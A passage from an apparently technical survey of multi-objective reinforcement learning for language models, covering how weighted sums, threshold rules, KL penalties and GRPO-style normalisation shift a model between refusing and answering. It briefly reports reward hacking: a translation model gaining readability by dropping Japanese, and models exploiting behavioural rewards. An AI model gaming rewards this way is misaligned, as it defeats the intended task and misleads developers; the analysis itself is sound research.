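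Suppose the code prompts in a batch would help a mathematics prompt by 1 unit if they had all the weight, and the safety prompts would harm it by 1 unit if they had all the weight. The effects cancel at equal weights, but a net benefit of 0.1 units remains at 55% code and 45% safety. This effect is proportional to the change in shares, so a single update doesn't produce a jump like the switch between refusing and answering, though the effect could become large over thousands of updates.

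A domain's data share also determines how much practice the model gets in it. In a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, raising a domain's share from 5% to 10% increases its questions from about 16,600 to 33,300. A model far from the optimum may improve a good deal with the extra practice.

Xu warns that a policy trained on, say, 90% coding data may behave unpredictably on a different mixture of tasks. This warning applies better to ambiguous prompts and to domains with too little training data than to prompts that clearly belong to one domain. The ideal policy gives no reason to expect unpredictable behavior on those clear prompts, because its response to a prompt does not depend on which other prompts users send.

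### Why weighted sums favour extremes

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes weighted sums as by far the most popular way to combine objectives in decision problems of this kind. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies of language models with several rewards also combine the rewards into a single number, though not always with a fixed weighted sum.

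A fixed weighted sum turns the problem into one with a single reward, for which some deterministic policy is always optimal. Roijers and colleagues show that the best achievable value then follows a series of connected straight lines as the weight changes. Each line corresponds to one policy, so the optimal policy switches abruptly at each corner even though the value changes continuously. In the refusal example, as w increases, the best value falls along 1 − w until it reaches 0.556, then rises along 0.2 + 0.8w.

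Some reasonable compromises are not optimal for any weight. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner choosing among three sites. Two sites each contain a different mineral, and the third contains both in smaller amounts. The owner may want the third site to serve different clients, but it can hold so little of each mineral that no pair of prices makes it the most valuable.

The same can happen to a partial answer about the car door, such as one that explains how to find a locksmith. If it scores 0.5 on both safety and helpfulness, its weighted sum is 0.5 at every weight. The better of the two extremes always scores at least 0.556, so the partial answer is never the best response. If both its scores rise to 0.6, it becomes the best response for safety weights between 0.4 and 0.5. A compromise with high enough scores therefore replaces one large jump with two smaller ones.

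A policy can also choose at random between the extremes. Refusing half the time earns an average of 0.5 on safety and 0.6 on helpfulness, which beats the weaker partial answer. Roijers and colleagues prove that such mixtures can match or beat any policy that the weighted sums miss. But in this example a mixture is optimal only when the weight is exactly 4/9, and at that weight all mixtures are equally good, so the reward cannot keep the policy at 50% refusals. Random choice may also be unacceptable in itself, as Roijers and colleagues point out for medical treatment.

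Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, measured how unevenly outcomes can respond to evenly spaced weights. They trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward for quality and another for factual faithfulness. The largest distance between the average scores of models at neighbouring weights was about six times the smallest. Each estimate used batches of only 64 prompts, so noise may account for part of this ratio. In a treasure-hunting game whose results had no random variation, the ratio was about 17.

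For a single decision with a KL penalty, at a given weight and penalty strength, outcomes change with the weight at a rate proportional to the variance of R₁ − R₂ across the policy's answers. If the difference is the same for every answer, the variance is zero and changing the weight shifts all the scores equally, so outcomes stay the same. The variance is high when the policy splits its probability between answers on which the reward models disagree in opposite directions, such as refusals and full answers.

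Other ways of combining rewards, such as the Tchebycheff rule, can select compromises that a weighted sum misses. The Tchebycheff rule picks the answer whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score is smallest. With equal weights and an ideal of 1 on both rewards, this ranks answers by the lower of their two scores, so the partial answer wins with 0.5, against 0.2 for the refusal and 0 for the full answer. The choice can still jump when the weights change, because the refusal wins once the safety weight exceeds about 0.615.

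*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) instead adjusts the weights during training and reports that this reaches better trade-offs in fewer steps than fixed weights do. The effective reward then changes even when the reward models stay the same, so Xu's fixed-weight theorems do not cover this method.

### Rules that switch between reward models

Thresholds can create jumps even without a near-tie. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early example in an open chat model. Meta tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe answers. The combined reward was the safety score for tagged prompts and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

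Consider an untagged request for which the two responses score as follows:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Refusal | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The full answer leads the refusal by 0.70. If Meta retrained the safety model and the full answer's safety score fell from 0.16 to 0.14, its combined reward would drop from 0.90 to 0.14, and the refusal would score higher. A small change in one component can therefore change which answer scores highest, even when the gap in combined reward is large. Xu's assumption excludes this case because the weights here depend on the reward models.

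The rule can also lower an answer's combined reward when its safety score improves. An answer with a safety score of 0.14 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 has a combined reward of 0.14. If its safety score rises to 0.16, its combined reward falls to 0.05.

Meta reports that, on its safety test set, 89% of the answers the threshold flagged were unsafe (precision) and that it caught 55% of the unsafe answers (recall). Many unsafe answers to untagged prompts could therefore have received a reward based on helpfulness alone. The rule gave strong protection against answers with very low safety scores, but the reward could jump near a score of 0.15.

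Developers use rules in which one score limits the influence of another, often because a plain sum lets a model offset failure on one score with success on another. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) uses the term "seesaw effect" for training that raises easy scores, such as those based on length, at the expense of factual consistency. It proposes a gate that sharply reduces the whole reward when any essential score is near zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that a model stopped exploiting its behavioural rewards once these depended on correctness. It recommends such a gate over adjusting the weights further. However, the gate fails if the model almost never earns credit for correctness, because the behavioural rewards then have no effect.

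A hard gate is less fragile when the controlling score is a reliable pass or fail, because no answer can cross the gate through a small change in score. *H²R* (2026) tests such a gate on mathematics, where a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns between 0.6 and 1, depending on its reasoning. An error in the correctness checker would still change an answer's reward by at least 0.6. Accuracy was 45.65% with the hard gate, 41.30% with a softer one and 39.13% with none. These percentages match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so if the test was that small, the hard gate led by only two or three problems. The result is still a useful counterexample to the idea that smoother rewards always train better models.

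For rewards that vary continuously, multiplication is a smoother alternative. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the task reward by a factor that falls gradually as an answer grows longer than the others in its group, so a short answer with zero task reward gets no credit for brevity. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model trained this way scored 44.0 with an average of 8,760 tokens per answer, compared with 41.0 and 12,885 tokens for standard GRPO.

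If two scores lie between 0 and 1, and each changes by at most ε, their product changes by at most 2ε. It therefore has no sudden jump like the one at Meta's threshold. The choice of rule still matters a great deal, as the car-door example shows with the same reward models throughout:

| Rule | Refusal | Full answer | Partial answer | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, safety weight 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Full answer |
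| Weighted sum, safety weight 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Refusal |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Partial answer |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.25 | Partial answer |
| Llama 2's rule, tagged prompt | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Refusal |
| Llama 2's rule, untagged prompt | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Partial answer |

Under the product rule, the partial answer scores only 0.05 higher than the refusal. If the partial answer's helpfulness score fell from 0.5 to 0.39, its product would be 0.195 and the refusal would score higher.

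## How far entropy and KL penalties smooth the response

The jumps described so far happen because the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however small that answer's lead. With an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, the optimal policy instead gives every answer some probability, with more for higher scores, and shifts gradually as the scores change. The shift is more abrupt when the coefficient is smaller, and developers of language models usually set it very low.

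### From the best answer to a softmax

Entropy, H = −Σ π(y) · log π(y), measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. It is 0 for a policy that always writes the same answer, 0.33 for a 90–10 split and 0.69 for an even split between two answers. An entropy bonus adds α · H to the reward, where α is a positive coefficient.

With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy over whole answers is

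π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that no other policy does as well. For any policy π, the penalised objective equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for all policies, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. If the starting model gives every answer the same probability, the KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus, as Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, point out, and the formula becomes an ordinary softmax.

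For two answers A and B, Z(x) cancels, and the odds are

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

A lead equal to β multiplies the starting odds by about 2.7, and a lead of 5β multiplies them by about 148.

### Limits on how far the policy can move

For token-by-token writing with an entropy bonus, Xu proves that changing the reward models by at most ε changes the optimal next-token probabilities by

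total variation distance ≤ ε / (2α(1 − γ)).

The proof adapts the earlier bound on values. The only change to the Bellman equation is that α · log Σ exp(Q/α) replaces the maximum over next tokens. This "soft" maximum, like the ordinary one, cannot change by more than the largest change in the values it combines, so the limit of ε/(1 − γ) still holds.

The last step converts values into probabilities. Probability moves fastest when the values of one group of tokens rise and all other values fall by the same amount. A group with total probability p then gains probability at a rate of 2p(1 − p)/α. This rate peaks at 1/(2α) when p is one half, which gives the bound.

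With α = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the constant is 50,000. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the guarantee is trivial unless the reward changes by less than 0.00002. A retrained neural reward model will almost never match its predecessor that closely on every answer.

For whole answers with one score each, the last step alone gives a limit of ε/(2β). The starting model doesn't affect this limit, because it only adds a fixed number to each answer's value. For a reward change of 0.01, the limit is 0.05 at β = 0.1 and 0.125 at β = 0.04. At β = 0.001 it is 5, which is again too large to rule anything out. A sharper proof would not help at this β, because the exact worst case, tanh(ε/(2β)), is 0.9999.

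Zhang and colleagues prove a related result in a study of privacy, which asks how much the output of a KL-penalised policy can reveal about one item of training data. If changing one item changes the reward by at most ε, no output's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2ε/β). They also derive a limit for a reward model learned from human comparisons, which tightens as the number of comparisons grows. For a simple reward model that adds up 1,000 features and is trained on DeepSeek's 66,000 comparisons, under favourable assumptions about the data, changing one label could change an output's probability by a factor of at most 13 at β = 0.1 and at most e²⁵⁴ at β = 0.001.

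### The refusal example with a penalty

Suppose the starting model answers the car-door question half the time and refuses half the time. The optimal policy then depends on β as follows:

| β | Full answers at safety weight 0.44 | Full answers at 0.45 | Change in weight that takes full answers from 90% to 10% | Refusals at weight 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 99.97% | Under 0.01% | 0.002 | Under 0.01% |
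| 0.01 | 69.0% | 26.9% | 0.024 | Under 0.01% |
| 0.04 | 55.0% | 43.8% | 0.10 | Under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 52.0% | 47.5% | 0.24 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 50.2% | 49.8% | More than 1 | 39.2% |

At β = 0.001, the value used in *DeepSeek-R1* and in Xu's runs, the policy is technically continuous but still switches almost completely between 0.44 and 0.45. At β = 0.1, the same change moves it by 4.5 percentage points.

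These figures assume that training uses the raw scores. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation within each group, which turns a lead of 0.008 into a lead of 2 when half the group are refusals and half are full answers. At β = 0.1, the odds are then e²⁰ to 1, and the penalty hardly smooths anything. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, note that their GRPO recipe discards the scale of the reward, so trained policies end up about equally far from the starting model whatever the reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* tested a penalty of β = 1 on small models. With both the penalty and GRPO's division, learning needed about as many successful groups as with neither.

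### The price in accuracy and randomness

In the table's last column, the combined reward for a full answer is 0.44 higher than for a refusal, yet with a coefficient of 1 the model still refuses 39% of the time. Xu describes this drawback as a blurring of the output, and adds that a more random policy may sometimes write flawed or invented content that scores only slightly below the best answer.

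Raising the KL penalty coefficient β lowers accuracy most on hard problems. If the starting model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and a correct solution earns a reward of 1, the optimal policy solves it 96% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 13% at β = 0.2 and 3% at β = 0.3. If the starting model solves it once in 10 tries, the optimal policy still solves it 76% of the time at β = 0.3. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over 10 seeds.

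By this calculation β = 0.1 looks like a good compromise, but developers go as low as 0.001, partly because the KL penalty adds up over the tokens of an answer. If a policy differs from the starting model by a KL divergence of just 0.01 per token, the total divergence over 5,000 tokens is 50. The penalty is then 5 at β = 0.1, far more than the reward for a correct answer, and 0.05 at β = 0.001. Even the smaller penalty can matter in practice. *Kevin* (2025), which trains a model to write programs for graphics chips, reports that the reward stopped rising with β = 0.001 and kept rising with no penalty, so its developers controlled instability by limiting the size of updates instead.

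Entropy bonuses cause problems at similarly small coefficients. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the entropy of one token can reach 11.5. In Xu's discounted objective with α = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, completely random text could receive a total bonus of 1.15, more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Developers often limit the total by averaging the bonus over the answer's tokens, but large coefficients still cause problems. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a coefficient of 0.005, and its output had become far too random by step 40, which did not happen at 0.001. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) found that a coefficient of 0.1 made accuracy drop suddenly and answers become much longer.

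The benefit of an entropy bonus is also uncertain. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports little gain from the usual bonus and attributes this to the huge number of possible responses, few of which are good. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), finds strong results both with and without entropy bonuses. Xu's theorem proves that a large enough bonus would smooth the response, but a bonus that large may make a language model perform worse.

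### The starting model as tie-breaker

When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential in the odds formula equals 1, so their odds stay the same as in the starting model. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers. The starting model gives the three correct ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the two wrong ones 0.25 each. With a pass/fail reward and no penalty, every mixture of the correct answers is optimal. Adding a KL penalty makes the optimum unique, and as β shrinks towards zero, the probabilities of the correct answers approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which are their starting probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

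This tie-break is fragile when β is small. A bonus of 0.005 for the first answer raises its share from 20% to 97% at β = 0.001, but only to 21% at β = 0.1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that, at a coefficient of 0.001, differences in reward leave effectively one solution, and equal rewards preserve the starting model's bias.

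The response is steadier when the starting model strongly favours one answer. If the starting model gives a full answer to the car-door question nine times out of ten, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives one 90.7% of the time at a safety weight of 0.44 and 89.1% at 0.45. The even split, where the policy is most sensitive, moves from a weight of 0.444 to 0.567. At β = 0.001 it moves only to 0.446. A penalty can therefore stabilise the response to one prompt but leave another prompt at its most sensitive point, because the reward difference there offsets the starting preference.

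All these results assume that the policy can represent any set of probabilities, which a neural network cannot do exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for the five answers. The first is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in nearly their starting proportions. The second is correct 98% of the time but gives the third answer with probability 0.88. The first scores higher on the penalised objective at high β, and the second scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. If a network could represent only these two policies, its best policy would jump by a total variation distance of 0.55 at that point, and a tiny change in reward could trigger the jump. Real networks can represent far more policies, but the penalty does not guarantee that they respond continuously. Dymetman argues that lowering β in practice tends to make them concentrate on a few correct answers.

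### Training that stops early or drops the penalty

A real run may end long before the KL penalty has much effect. At the first step the policy equals the starting model, so the penalty has no pull. In the two-answer case, the pull grows in proportion to the change in log-odds, while the push from the reward equals the difference in score. With β = 0.001 and a safety weight of 0.44, once the policy has moved from 50% to 69% full answers, the pull is 0.0008 and the push is 0.008. If training stops there, the change is small because there were few updates, and the penalty has contributed very little.

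*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* extends its result about slow training to the KL-penalised objective, so near-tied answers can keep roughly their starting odds for a long time. The optimum at β = 0.001 is also too extreme for training to reach. With helpfulness as the only reward, the optimal policy would favour the full answer over the refusal by e⁸⁰⁰ to 1. The near-total switch in the table is therefore a poor prediction for a short run, although GRPO's rescaling can speed up the movement.

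Dropping the KL term removes the unique target, but the starting model still influences which answers training reinforces. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning tends towards the policies closest to the starting model in KL divergence, among the many that solve a new task, even without an explicit penalty. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the low rate of forgetting to training on the model's own recent answers rather than to the KL term. Staying close to the starting model limits the effect of a changed reward, since two policies that are each within a total variation distance of 0.1 of the same starting model are within 0.2 of each other. But both papers studied forgetting, and neither retrained a model with a slightly different reward.

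The code that implements the penalty can also differ from the formula. Developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual GRPO estimator, which Xu also used, has a biased gradient and does not optimise the intended objective. For a single decision, its gradient is that of KL(π₀‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. In the refusal example at β = 0.001, the optimal share of full answers would then still switch from about 94% to 5%, a slightly less extreme change than before. Another estimator has an expected gradient of zero, so on average it imposes no penalty, whatever the coefficient.

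### Stability of training and sensitivity to rewards

Most experiments with these coefficients test whether training stays stable, not whether a changed reward produces a similar model. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, continued training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from its best checkpoint. Without a penalty, its score on a separate test soon fell even as the training reward kept rising. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall, while 1.0 prevented it by stopping the model from learning. The experiment shows that a moderate penalty does little to limit drift, but because the reward function stayed the same throughout, it doesn't show how the penalty affects sensitivity to reward changes.

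*S2T-RLHF* (2026) comes closer to the question by tracking how training reacts to noisy reward signals. A stricter KL constraint reduced the fluctuations for every method tested, but methods that assigned rewards to individual tokens still fluctuated more than the others. But this noise occurs within a single training run, and the study does not compare final models trained with two versions of a reward.

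Hamidieh and colleagues provide the best evidence on the effect of changing rewards. They trained specialist copies of a small language model, each on a single reward, then used the KL formula to predict the policy that training on a weighted sum of the rewards would produce. If the specialists were exactly optimal, the prediction would take the factor by which each specialist changed a starting probability, raise it to the power of that reward's weight, and multiply the starting probability by all the results. They checked the prediction against models trained directly on the combined rewards. It recovered most of the gain in reward, often with errors comparable to those of a second training run.

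This success suggests that sensitivity can be estimated more realistically from the odds that trained specialists reach. Suppose a helpfulness specialist favours full answers by 1,000 to 1, a safety specialist favours refusals by the same odds, and the starting model is evenly split. Moving 0.01 of weight from one specialist to the other then changes the share of full answers by at most about 3.5 percentage points, a much more gradual shift than the optimum gives at β = 0.001. However, Hamidieh and colleagues tested broad combinations of rewards and did not vary the KL coefficient, so their results do not show whether a larger one reduces the effect of a small reward change. Their average errors could also hide abrupt switches on a few ambiguous prompts.

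## How the training update changes the intended weights

In GRPO, a reward's influence on training depends on both its assigned weight and how much its scores vary among the answers to a prompt. Correctness and format rewards with equal weights can therefore influence training unequally. Because the variation in scores changes as the model learns, one reward can come to dominate training even if the reward weights stay fixed.

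### Spread acts as a second weight

Let σₖ be the standard deviation of reward k within a group of answers, and let zₖ be the number of standard deviations by which an answer scores above the group's mean. An answer's score on reward k is then the mean plus σₖzₖ. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, use this to show what GRPO does with a sum of rewards. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constants. With aggregation weights included, what remains is

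w₁σ₁z₁ + … + wₙσₙzₙ.

The weight that matters in practice is therefore wₖσₖ. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, express the same fact as a correlation. In very large groups, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards) / (σᵢ · σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the total reward. For uncorrelated rewards this is just σᵢ/σ. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The advantage then depends almost entirely on the second reward.

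Ichihara and colleagues prove the same result for a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, because dividing all the scores in a group by one number cannot change the balance between rewards. Any method that maximises a weighted sum has this property. The weights only multiply the rewards in the sum, so it is a mistake to read them as shares of importance.

For a pass/fail reward with success rate p, the spread is √(p(1 − p)). Suppose that, early in training, half the answers have the right format and 2% are correct. The spreads are 0.5 and 0.14, so format has 3.6 times the influence of correctness. Later, when 99% have the right format and 30% are correct, the spreads are 0.10 and 0.46, and correctness has 4.6 times the influence of format.

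Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. On the test texts, their Llama model's readability scores varied two to three and a half times as much as its accuracy scores. GRPO raised this model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model became more readable by avoiding difficult Japanese words, until it stopped writing Japanese at all. In one example, it rewrote an English sentence in simpler English and got a readability score of 0.99. A language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

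MO-GRPO divides each reward by its spread before adding them. With this change, the two scores ended at 0.69 and 0.66, and the judge preferred the trained model 68.8% of the time. Translation into Chinese gave a similar result. The share of outputs that were not in Chinese was 14.7% before training, 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

The rewards' spread was only part of the problem. Text in the wrong language scored high on readability, and adding a penalty for non-Chinese text cut GRPO's rate of such outputs to 1.2%. GRPO also caused no visible trade-off in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Dividing each reward by a fixed spread, estimated once before training, prevented the failure as well, so a sensible scale seems to matter more than recalculating it for every group.

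A reward may also have a large spread purely because it is noisy. In a simulation, Ichihara and colleagues trained a small network to choose among 50 options, using three rewards whose random noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. All three rewards favoured the same options on average, so there was no trade-off between them. GRPO still learned more slowly than MO-GRPO over five seeds, because the noisiest reward outweighed the others.

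### Dividing by the spread of the total

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the total can also remove information about how far apart the answers' totals are. Liu and colleagues give an example with two answers and two pass/fail rewards. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (if the standard deviation is computed by dividing by one less than the number of answers), and so do totals of 0 and 2 or 1 and 2. If one answer fails both tests, the other therefore gets the same reinforcement whether it passes one test or both.

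Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, as MO-GRPO does, then adds the results and rescales them across the whole batch. Before the rescaling, totals of 0 and 2 give advantages of ±1.41, twice as large as for totals of 0 and 1. With two equally weighted rewards, GDPO gives no signal when all the answers have the same total, because any difference between answers in one reward is matched by an equal and opposite difference in the other, so the normalised values cancel exactly. Liu and colleagues wrongly claim that it can give a signal in such cases, as when two of three answers pass only the first test and the third passes only the second.

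GDPO can separate tied answers when the rest of the group differs, but which one it prefers depends on the company. Take a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format, each with a total of 1:

| Other two answers in the group | GRPO, both answers | GDPO, correct answer | GDPO, well-formatted answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One wrong but well formatted, one wrong on both | +0.58 | +0.73 | +0.42 |
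| One correct but badly formatted, one wrong on both | +0.58 | +0.42 | +0.73 |

These figures are calculated by dividing by the number of answers and leaving out the batch step. GDPO gives more weight to whichever success is rarer in the group. Over many groups this helps the harder reward, but in a small group, chance in sampling can reverse which of two answers gets the higher advantage. Under GRPO, the answer with the higher total reward always gets the higher advantage.

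Liu and colleagues compared the methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call external tools, with five runs of 100 steps for each method:

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO's lead in accuracy is modest, and it shrank to 1.7 points on a 3-billion-parameter model. The 0% is more striking. It is an average over five runs, so every run failed to learn the format, and an unlucky seed cannot explain that. Changing only the update, with the same rewards, weights and data, reliably produced a very different model.

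Removing the division changes how much each group counts, but not the balance between format and correctness within a group. When the answers in a group are equally correct and differ only in format, the division makes their advantages as large as those in any other group. Without it, their advantages cannot exceed 1, while those in groups that differ in correctness can be several times larger, because the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3. The model may therefore have had too little training on format. Liu and colleagues describe the failure more generally, as instability.

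The division also changes how much questions of different difficulty count. For a pass/fail reward, a group's total weight, the sum of its absolute advantages, is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) with the division and to p(1 − p) without it, where p is the fraction of tries that pass. With the division, a question the model solves once in 16 tries counts 48% as much as one it solves half the time, compared with 23% without it. Like the Allen Institute for AI, DeepSeek dropped the division in a later model, V3.2, to reduce this bias, according to Liu and colleagues.

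This affects whole domains in a data mixture. If a model solves one in 16 code questions and half of its mathematics questions, and the mixture has equal numbers of prompts from each, code has about half the influence of mathematics with the division and about a quarter without it. Code's influence grows as the model improves, even though the mixture stays the same.

### How a reward can fall despite a positive weight

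Even a reward with a large weight can decline during training. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, a February 2026 paper by Yining Lu and Meng Jiang, gives a condition for this. After a small training step, the average of reward m changes by approximately

η · E[Cov(rₘ, s)],

where η is the step size and s is the combined score. The covariance is taken over the model's current answers to one prompt, and E averages it over prompts. The reasoning is short. The step multiplies each answer's probability by exp(ηs) and rescales, so answers with an above-average combined score become more common. Reward m rises if those answers also tend to score well on reward m, and falls if they tend to score badly.

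For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(rₘ, s) = wₘσₘ² + Σ wⱼ · Cov(rₘ, rⱼ),

with the sum running over the other rewards. The first part is never negative, so a reward falls only when it conflicts with the others strongly enough to outweigh its own variance. A reward that the model almost never earns has little variance, which makes it easy to outweigh.

The sign can change during training. Suppose a model is trained for accuracy, conciseness and clarity with weights of one third each, and writes three kinds of answer to a problem:

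| Answer | Rewards earned | Combined score | Share at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long, unclear and wrong | None | 0 | 50% |
| Long, unclear and correct | Accuracy | 1/3 | 30% |
| Short, clear and wrong | Conciseness and clarity | 2/3 | 20% |

The average combined score starts at 0.23, so the correct answer, which scores 1/3, is above average and becomes more common. But the short wrong answer gains faster and raises the average. Once the average passes 1/3, the correct answer starts to decline. Under the idealised update, with the rewards and weights fixed, accuracy rises from 30% to 32%, then falls to 13% by the time short wrong answers make up 85% of the total.

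This reversal is gradual, unlike the jumps in the reward-policy map. The covariance passes through zero, so accuracy changes very slowly around the turning point, and a slightly different weight would only make the reversal happen a little earlier or later. Two models trained with slightly different weights could still differ in accuracy if one stopped training just before a steep decline and the other stopped during it.

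Lu and Jiang tested eight ways of combining rewards, including their own, on three Qwen models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics problems, with pass/fail rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On two of the models, every established method caused what the paper calls cross-objective interference, in which some rewards improve while others get worse. Plain weighted sums, for example, quickly reduced accuracy on one model while improving conciseness and clarity. Other methods maintained accuracy but did little to improve the other two rewards. The third model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, could improve on all three rewards with the same methods.

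Lu and Jiang measured the angles between the rewards' gradients and found that the gradients were mostly neutral or slightly aligned. This gives little support to the usual explanation for such trade-offs, which is that the rewards push the parameters in opposite directions. The difference between models also suggests that the conflict depends on which answers a model already tends to write, as in the example above, and not on the rewards alone.

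The simplest form of the covariance condition assumes that the probabilities for each prompt can be adjusted freely, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts. The paper extends the condition to clipped updates, provided that clipping removes only a small part of the gradient.

The proposed remedy tracks a running average of each reward's covariance with the clipped advantages and raises the reward's weight when that average falls below a target. It gave the most balanced results on all three models, and the weight on accuracy grew far more than the others. Developers still have to choose the targets instead of the weights, and these were 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the other two rewards.

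### What the newer methods correct

Several methods from 2026 are meant to repair GRPO's handling of multiple rewards. Two of them change only the number that divides the total reward. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) divides by the square root of the sum of the correlations between all pairs of rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides by the weighted sum of the rewards' separate spreads.

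The weights in Jiang and colleagues' method are proportional to wₖσₖ, which are the weights GRPO already applies, although they present the method as adapting each reward's weight to its variance. For the same group of answers, DVAO and CorrGRPO push in the same direction as GRPO and differ only in how hard they push. Hu and colleagues prove this for CorrGRPO.

How hard they push matters near a tie. In the car-door example, with refusals and full answers each making up half the group, the refusal's advantage is as follows:

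| Method | Safety weight 0.44 | Safety weight 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | −1 | +1 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | −0.004 | +0.005 |
| DVAO | −0.009 | +0.011 |
| GDPO, before the batch step | −0.12 | −0.10 |

GRPO's update reverses direction at full strength because its division magnifies even a tiny lead of one reward over the other. DVAO divides by the spreads of safety and helpfulness, which stay large when the two rewards cancel, so its reversal is about a hundred times weaker.

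CorrGRPO does badly here. The two rewards have a correlation of −1, so the four entries in their correlation matrix add up to zero, and only a small constant in the formula prevents division by zero. The advantages could therefore be enormous. They would be less extreme in groups with more varied answers, but the method magnifies small differences in the total reward where the rewards conflict most.

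GDPO favours the full answer at both weights. It normalises each reward separately, so the refusal's lead of 1 in safety counts the same as the full answer's lead of 0.8 in helpfulness, and the critical weight moves from 0.444 to 0.5. A developer who switched from GRPO to GDPO and kept a safety weight of 0.45 would reverse the direction of training on this prompt. But if retraining the safety model reduced the refusal's lead to 0.95, this would not affect GDPO, because GDPO ignores changes in a reward's scale.

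Separate normalisation amplifies small score changes when the scores for one reward are nearly equal. Jiang and colleagues show that, when each reward is normalised separately, the effect of a score change on an answer's advantage is proportional to wₖ/σₖ, the reward's weight divided by the spread of its scores. This effect grows without limit as the spread shrinks. Take eight answers and two equally weighted rewards, with spreads of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.01 for safety. Raising the safety score of an average answer by 0.001 changes its advantage by about 0.044 under separate normalisation and 0.0017 under DVAO. If a retrained reward model slightly reshuffles nearly equal scores, separate normalisation turns this noise into a substantial training signal.

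RDPO, the method of Bai and colleagues, replaces each reward's scores with positions on a bell curve, compressing large gaps so that one outlier cannot dominate the group. It then applies whitening, a transformation that removes correlations between rewards. When a task has only two rewards with equal spread, whitening leaves their relative influence unchanged and divides their sum by √(1 + ρ), where ρ is their correlation. This scales the sum up by 41% when the correlation is −0.5 and down by 18% when it is +0.5. Three of the four tasks in the paper's training mixture had two rewards, so whitening probably acted largely as a change in the weights of the tasks.

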